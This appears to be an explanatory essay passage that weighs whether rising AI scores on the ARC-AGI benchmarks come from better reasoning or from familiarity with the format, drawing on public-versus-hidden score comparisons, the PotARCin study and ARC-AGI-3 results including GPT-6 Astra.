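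CompressARC, which won third prize among the contest's papers, is a tiny neural network that starts from random values for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as o3 at medium effort. A model can therefore reach the spring level of scores without familiarity with ARC, but NVARC's result suggests that familiarity can raise a small model's score well above that level.

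Each hidden puzzle follows a different rule, so even a commercial model familiar with the designers' habits must find that rule and apply it without a single wrong cell. More thinking also helps when the training is identical, as when o3 went from 1.9% at low effort to 6.5% at high effort. Familiarity with the format can't explain that difference, though it may make the thinking more productive.

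Vahdati and colleagues conclude that higher scores alone aren't enough to tell better reasoning from contamination or tuning to the benchmark. They propose transfer between versions of ARC as the key test and argue that leading models narrowed the gap between the first two versions only at a cost orders of magnitude higher. But in 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 far outscored Opus 4 at nearly the same cost per task, which contradicts their claim about cost. The models themselves had improved, whether through better reasoning or more practice.

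### Is reasoning bound to knowledge?

AI systems also improved on other hard reasoning tests in 2025. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned a perfect score at the ICPC, an international programming contest. Both contests use new problems, so these results are evidence of better reasoning.

Chollet and colleagues cite the same results to support a different claim, that AI reasoning depends on what the model already knows. In their view, the AI of 2025 could reliably automate a kind of task if the model's training data covered it well and the answers could be checked. Contest mathematics, programming and ARC puzzles meet both conditions. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know little about, so the foundation expects AGI to require some way of separating reasoning from knowledge.

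If this is right, better reasoning and familiarity both explain the rise, because the models reasoned better in 2025 but only about things they knew well.

The claim is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how well a model's training covers a subject. Inferring good coverage from a model's success would make every success confirm the claim. A fair test needs a kind of problem that is new to the models, and the foundation was building such a test, ARC-AGI-3.

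The companies' results on other tests suggest that the improvement was partly general and partly specific to ARC. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5.1 on science questions and software problems, but the reduction was larger on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* describes GPT-5.2 as setting records on ARC but about level with its competitors on other independent tests. Practice on ARC-style puzzles or better recall over long texts could explain the extra gain.

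### Public and hidden scores of the same systems

A system that has memorised the published tasks should score higher on them than on hidden tasks of equal difficulty. Few 2025 results include both scores, because companies usually announced only the semi-private one. The table includes the available results for systems built on 2025 models, with older and newer ones for comparison.

| System | Benchmark | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
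|---|---|---|---|
| Land's solver (2025 models) | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| Poetiq's program (2025 models, possibly different versions) | ARC-AGI-2 | over 60% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 8% | 4.5% |
| Brute-force program from 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% |

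In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 results, the three language models scored between a third and nearly half lower on hidden tasks than on published ones. The brute-force program, which was not trained on web pages, lost more than half of its score. The published tasks were easier, so the drop is little evidence of whether the language models had memorised them.

The public and hidden ARC-AGI-2 sets have matched difficulty, which makes the comparison fairer. All three systems did somewhat worse on the hidden tasks, but each gap is less than 1.5 standard errors. A slightly easier public set would produce all three gaps, so they are not independent evidence. Land's gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 14 points.

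These results limit how much the systems could have relied on memorised public answers, but they are almost no help in judging the effect of familiarity with the format. Similarly, a student who has worked through many past exam papers will do well on both old and new papers, so comparing the two scores would reveal only whether the student had memorised the old answers.

The comparison offers some evidence on whether semi-private tasks have leaked into training data through the companies' interfaces. Widespread leakage should raise semi-private scores relative to public ones, unless the models had also memorised the public tasks. In all three cases, the semi-private score was lower than the public one.

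### Testing whether models can use a rule in other ways

A model that understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin*, a September 2026 paper by Santa Fe Institute researchers, tests this with five additional exercises. Its name refers to "Potemkin understanding", which means passing a test of a concept but failing closely related questions that a person who understood it could answer.

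The benchmark uses the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each task comes with two programs, a generator that produces new examples of the rule and a verifier that computes the correct output for any input. The last column of the table shows each exercise applied to the invented puzzle in which coloured cells fall.

| Exercise | What the model must do | In the falling puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that works on the original examples and about 300 others | Write code that drops every coloured cell |
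| Classification | Judge whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes | Reject a pair in which a cell stops halfway down |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a grid and the same grid after the cells fall |
| Editing | Repair a corrupted pair without changing more than 70% of either grid | Move the stranded cell to the bottom |
| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output | Given 7 4 0 in the bottom row, raise one or both cells |

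The study tested five models from 2026 and none from 2025. Most ran at low reasoning effort, and each had one attempt per exercise. The study also tested them on P-ARC, 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand and judged between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. In the table, "standard" means completing the output grid as in an ordinary ARC test, and "all five" means passing every additional exercise for the same task.

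| Model | ARC-AGI-1, standard | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, standard | P-ARC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Much of the large drop from the standard score to the combined one comes from requiring a model to pass all five exercises for a task. GPT-5.4 passed each exercise between 74% and 85% of the time. If its successes were independent, it would pass all five on only 34% of tasks. It actually passed all five on 46.6%, because a model that passes one exercise for a task is more likely to pass the others.

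Ordinary unreliability also explains many of the failures. The researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different exercises, and about four-fifths as often (20.2%) when a single exercise was repeated five times.

*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another exercise, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. The 21.1% comes from programs that were counted as correct because they pass the original examples, but that fail on other grids.

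The frequency of such mistakes is more informative. The failure rates below are calculated from the study's counts, pooled over the five models, and cover only cases where the model's program passed the original examples.

| Mistake despite a correct program | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged an input-output pair | 7% | 19% |
| Invented an invalid pair | 16% | 40% |
| Gave an input that doesn't produce the required output | 10% | 30% |

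On the public tasks, models that could write the rule as a program could usually use it in other ways too, which suggests they understood most of those rules. They did much worse on the new tasks, as we would expect if familiarity explained the rise, but the new tasks were probably also harder. The P-ARC figures come from only 128 programs, nearly half of them by Claude, and some may contain a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples.

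The standard P-ARC scores are also ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.0%, far below its official 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, although P-ARC is supposed to be easier. Overfitting to ARC's style could explain the gap, but so could differences in test conditions, since the official test allowed two attempts and the model probably ran at a higher effort setting there. Claude Opus 4.6 used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4 on P-ARC and scored 64.0%, close to the 68.8% that Vahdati and colleagues report for it on ARC-AGI-2. Differences in thinking time may therefore explain much of Gemini's drop.

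The study's clearest evidence for reasoning is that when Claude had no thinking budget, the share of ARC-AGI-1 tasks on which it passed all five exercises fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Its training was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from thinking. But Claude has reportedly trained on these tasks, so the result can't show how well it would think about an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

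### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of transfer

ARC-AGI-3 changed the format much more. Its 135 environments are simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so an inefficient solution scores lower.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model tested at the launch in March 2026 scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

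ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by the two models. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with written solutions, and a person checked the findings. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but failed to work out how it helped. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step how to rotate a container and how to dip it in paint, but it never worked out that it should combine the two to copy a picture.

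The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. These mistakes are the most direct evidence for the claim that reasoning is bound to knowledge, because what the models remembered misled them. However, GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis used a separate run that prompted it to explain itself.

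The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't mean that the models learned nothing. Opus 4.7 earned 2.04% for one game after completing the first level in 37 actions, with a wrong theory of what clicking did, and getting stuck on the second. Unlike ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory over many turns, so a model could reason well about the examples it is given and still fail because it lacks one of those skills.

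Later results in ARC Prize's table show how loosely the two benchmarks are connected.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

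Grok 4.5 scored almost exactly the same on ARC-AGI-2 as GPT-5.2 Thinking had in December 2025, but only 0.32% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models of 2025 would therefore probably have scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 too. Whatever raised their ARC-AGI-2 scores to about 50% was not enough to handle an unfamiliar interactive game. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, though the table does not show whether both ran under the same conditions.

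The evidence favours a combined explanation of the 2025 scores. The models improved at reasoning, since they solved new puzzles with new rules, but they improved most in a familiar format that presented all the information at once. The evidence does not show how many points each factor contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of remembering

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that uses OpenAI's own software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

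| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving Astra's reasoning helped much more than raising the effort setting. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest setting, higher than its best score without preserved reasoning. Some failures under the standard conditions therefore came from losing track of earlier work rather than from an inability to understand the game. The same may be true of the models that scored below 1% in the spring, but ARC Prize's comparison covers only Astra.

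Astra was also efficient. At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could complete the games. It found instead that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people or better.

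Astra worked out hidden games without instructions, which counts against any claim that AI reasoning is permanently confined to static puzzles. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

But the familiarity argument applies to ARC-AGI-3 too. By May 2026, people and AI systems had played more than a million games on it, and the foundation had published demonstration games, replays and its analysis of how models failed. OpenAI could have used this material, or games like it, to train Astra. The hidden games rule out simple memorisation, as the hidden puzzles did, but not practice on the format.

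Astra's success also can't show that GPT-5.2 had a general reasoning ability nine months earlier. The March 2026 results are more relevant to the models of 2025, because companies had had little chance to practise on the new format. The foundation had released a few preview games in July 2025, so some practice was possible, but those games evidently gave the models little help.
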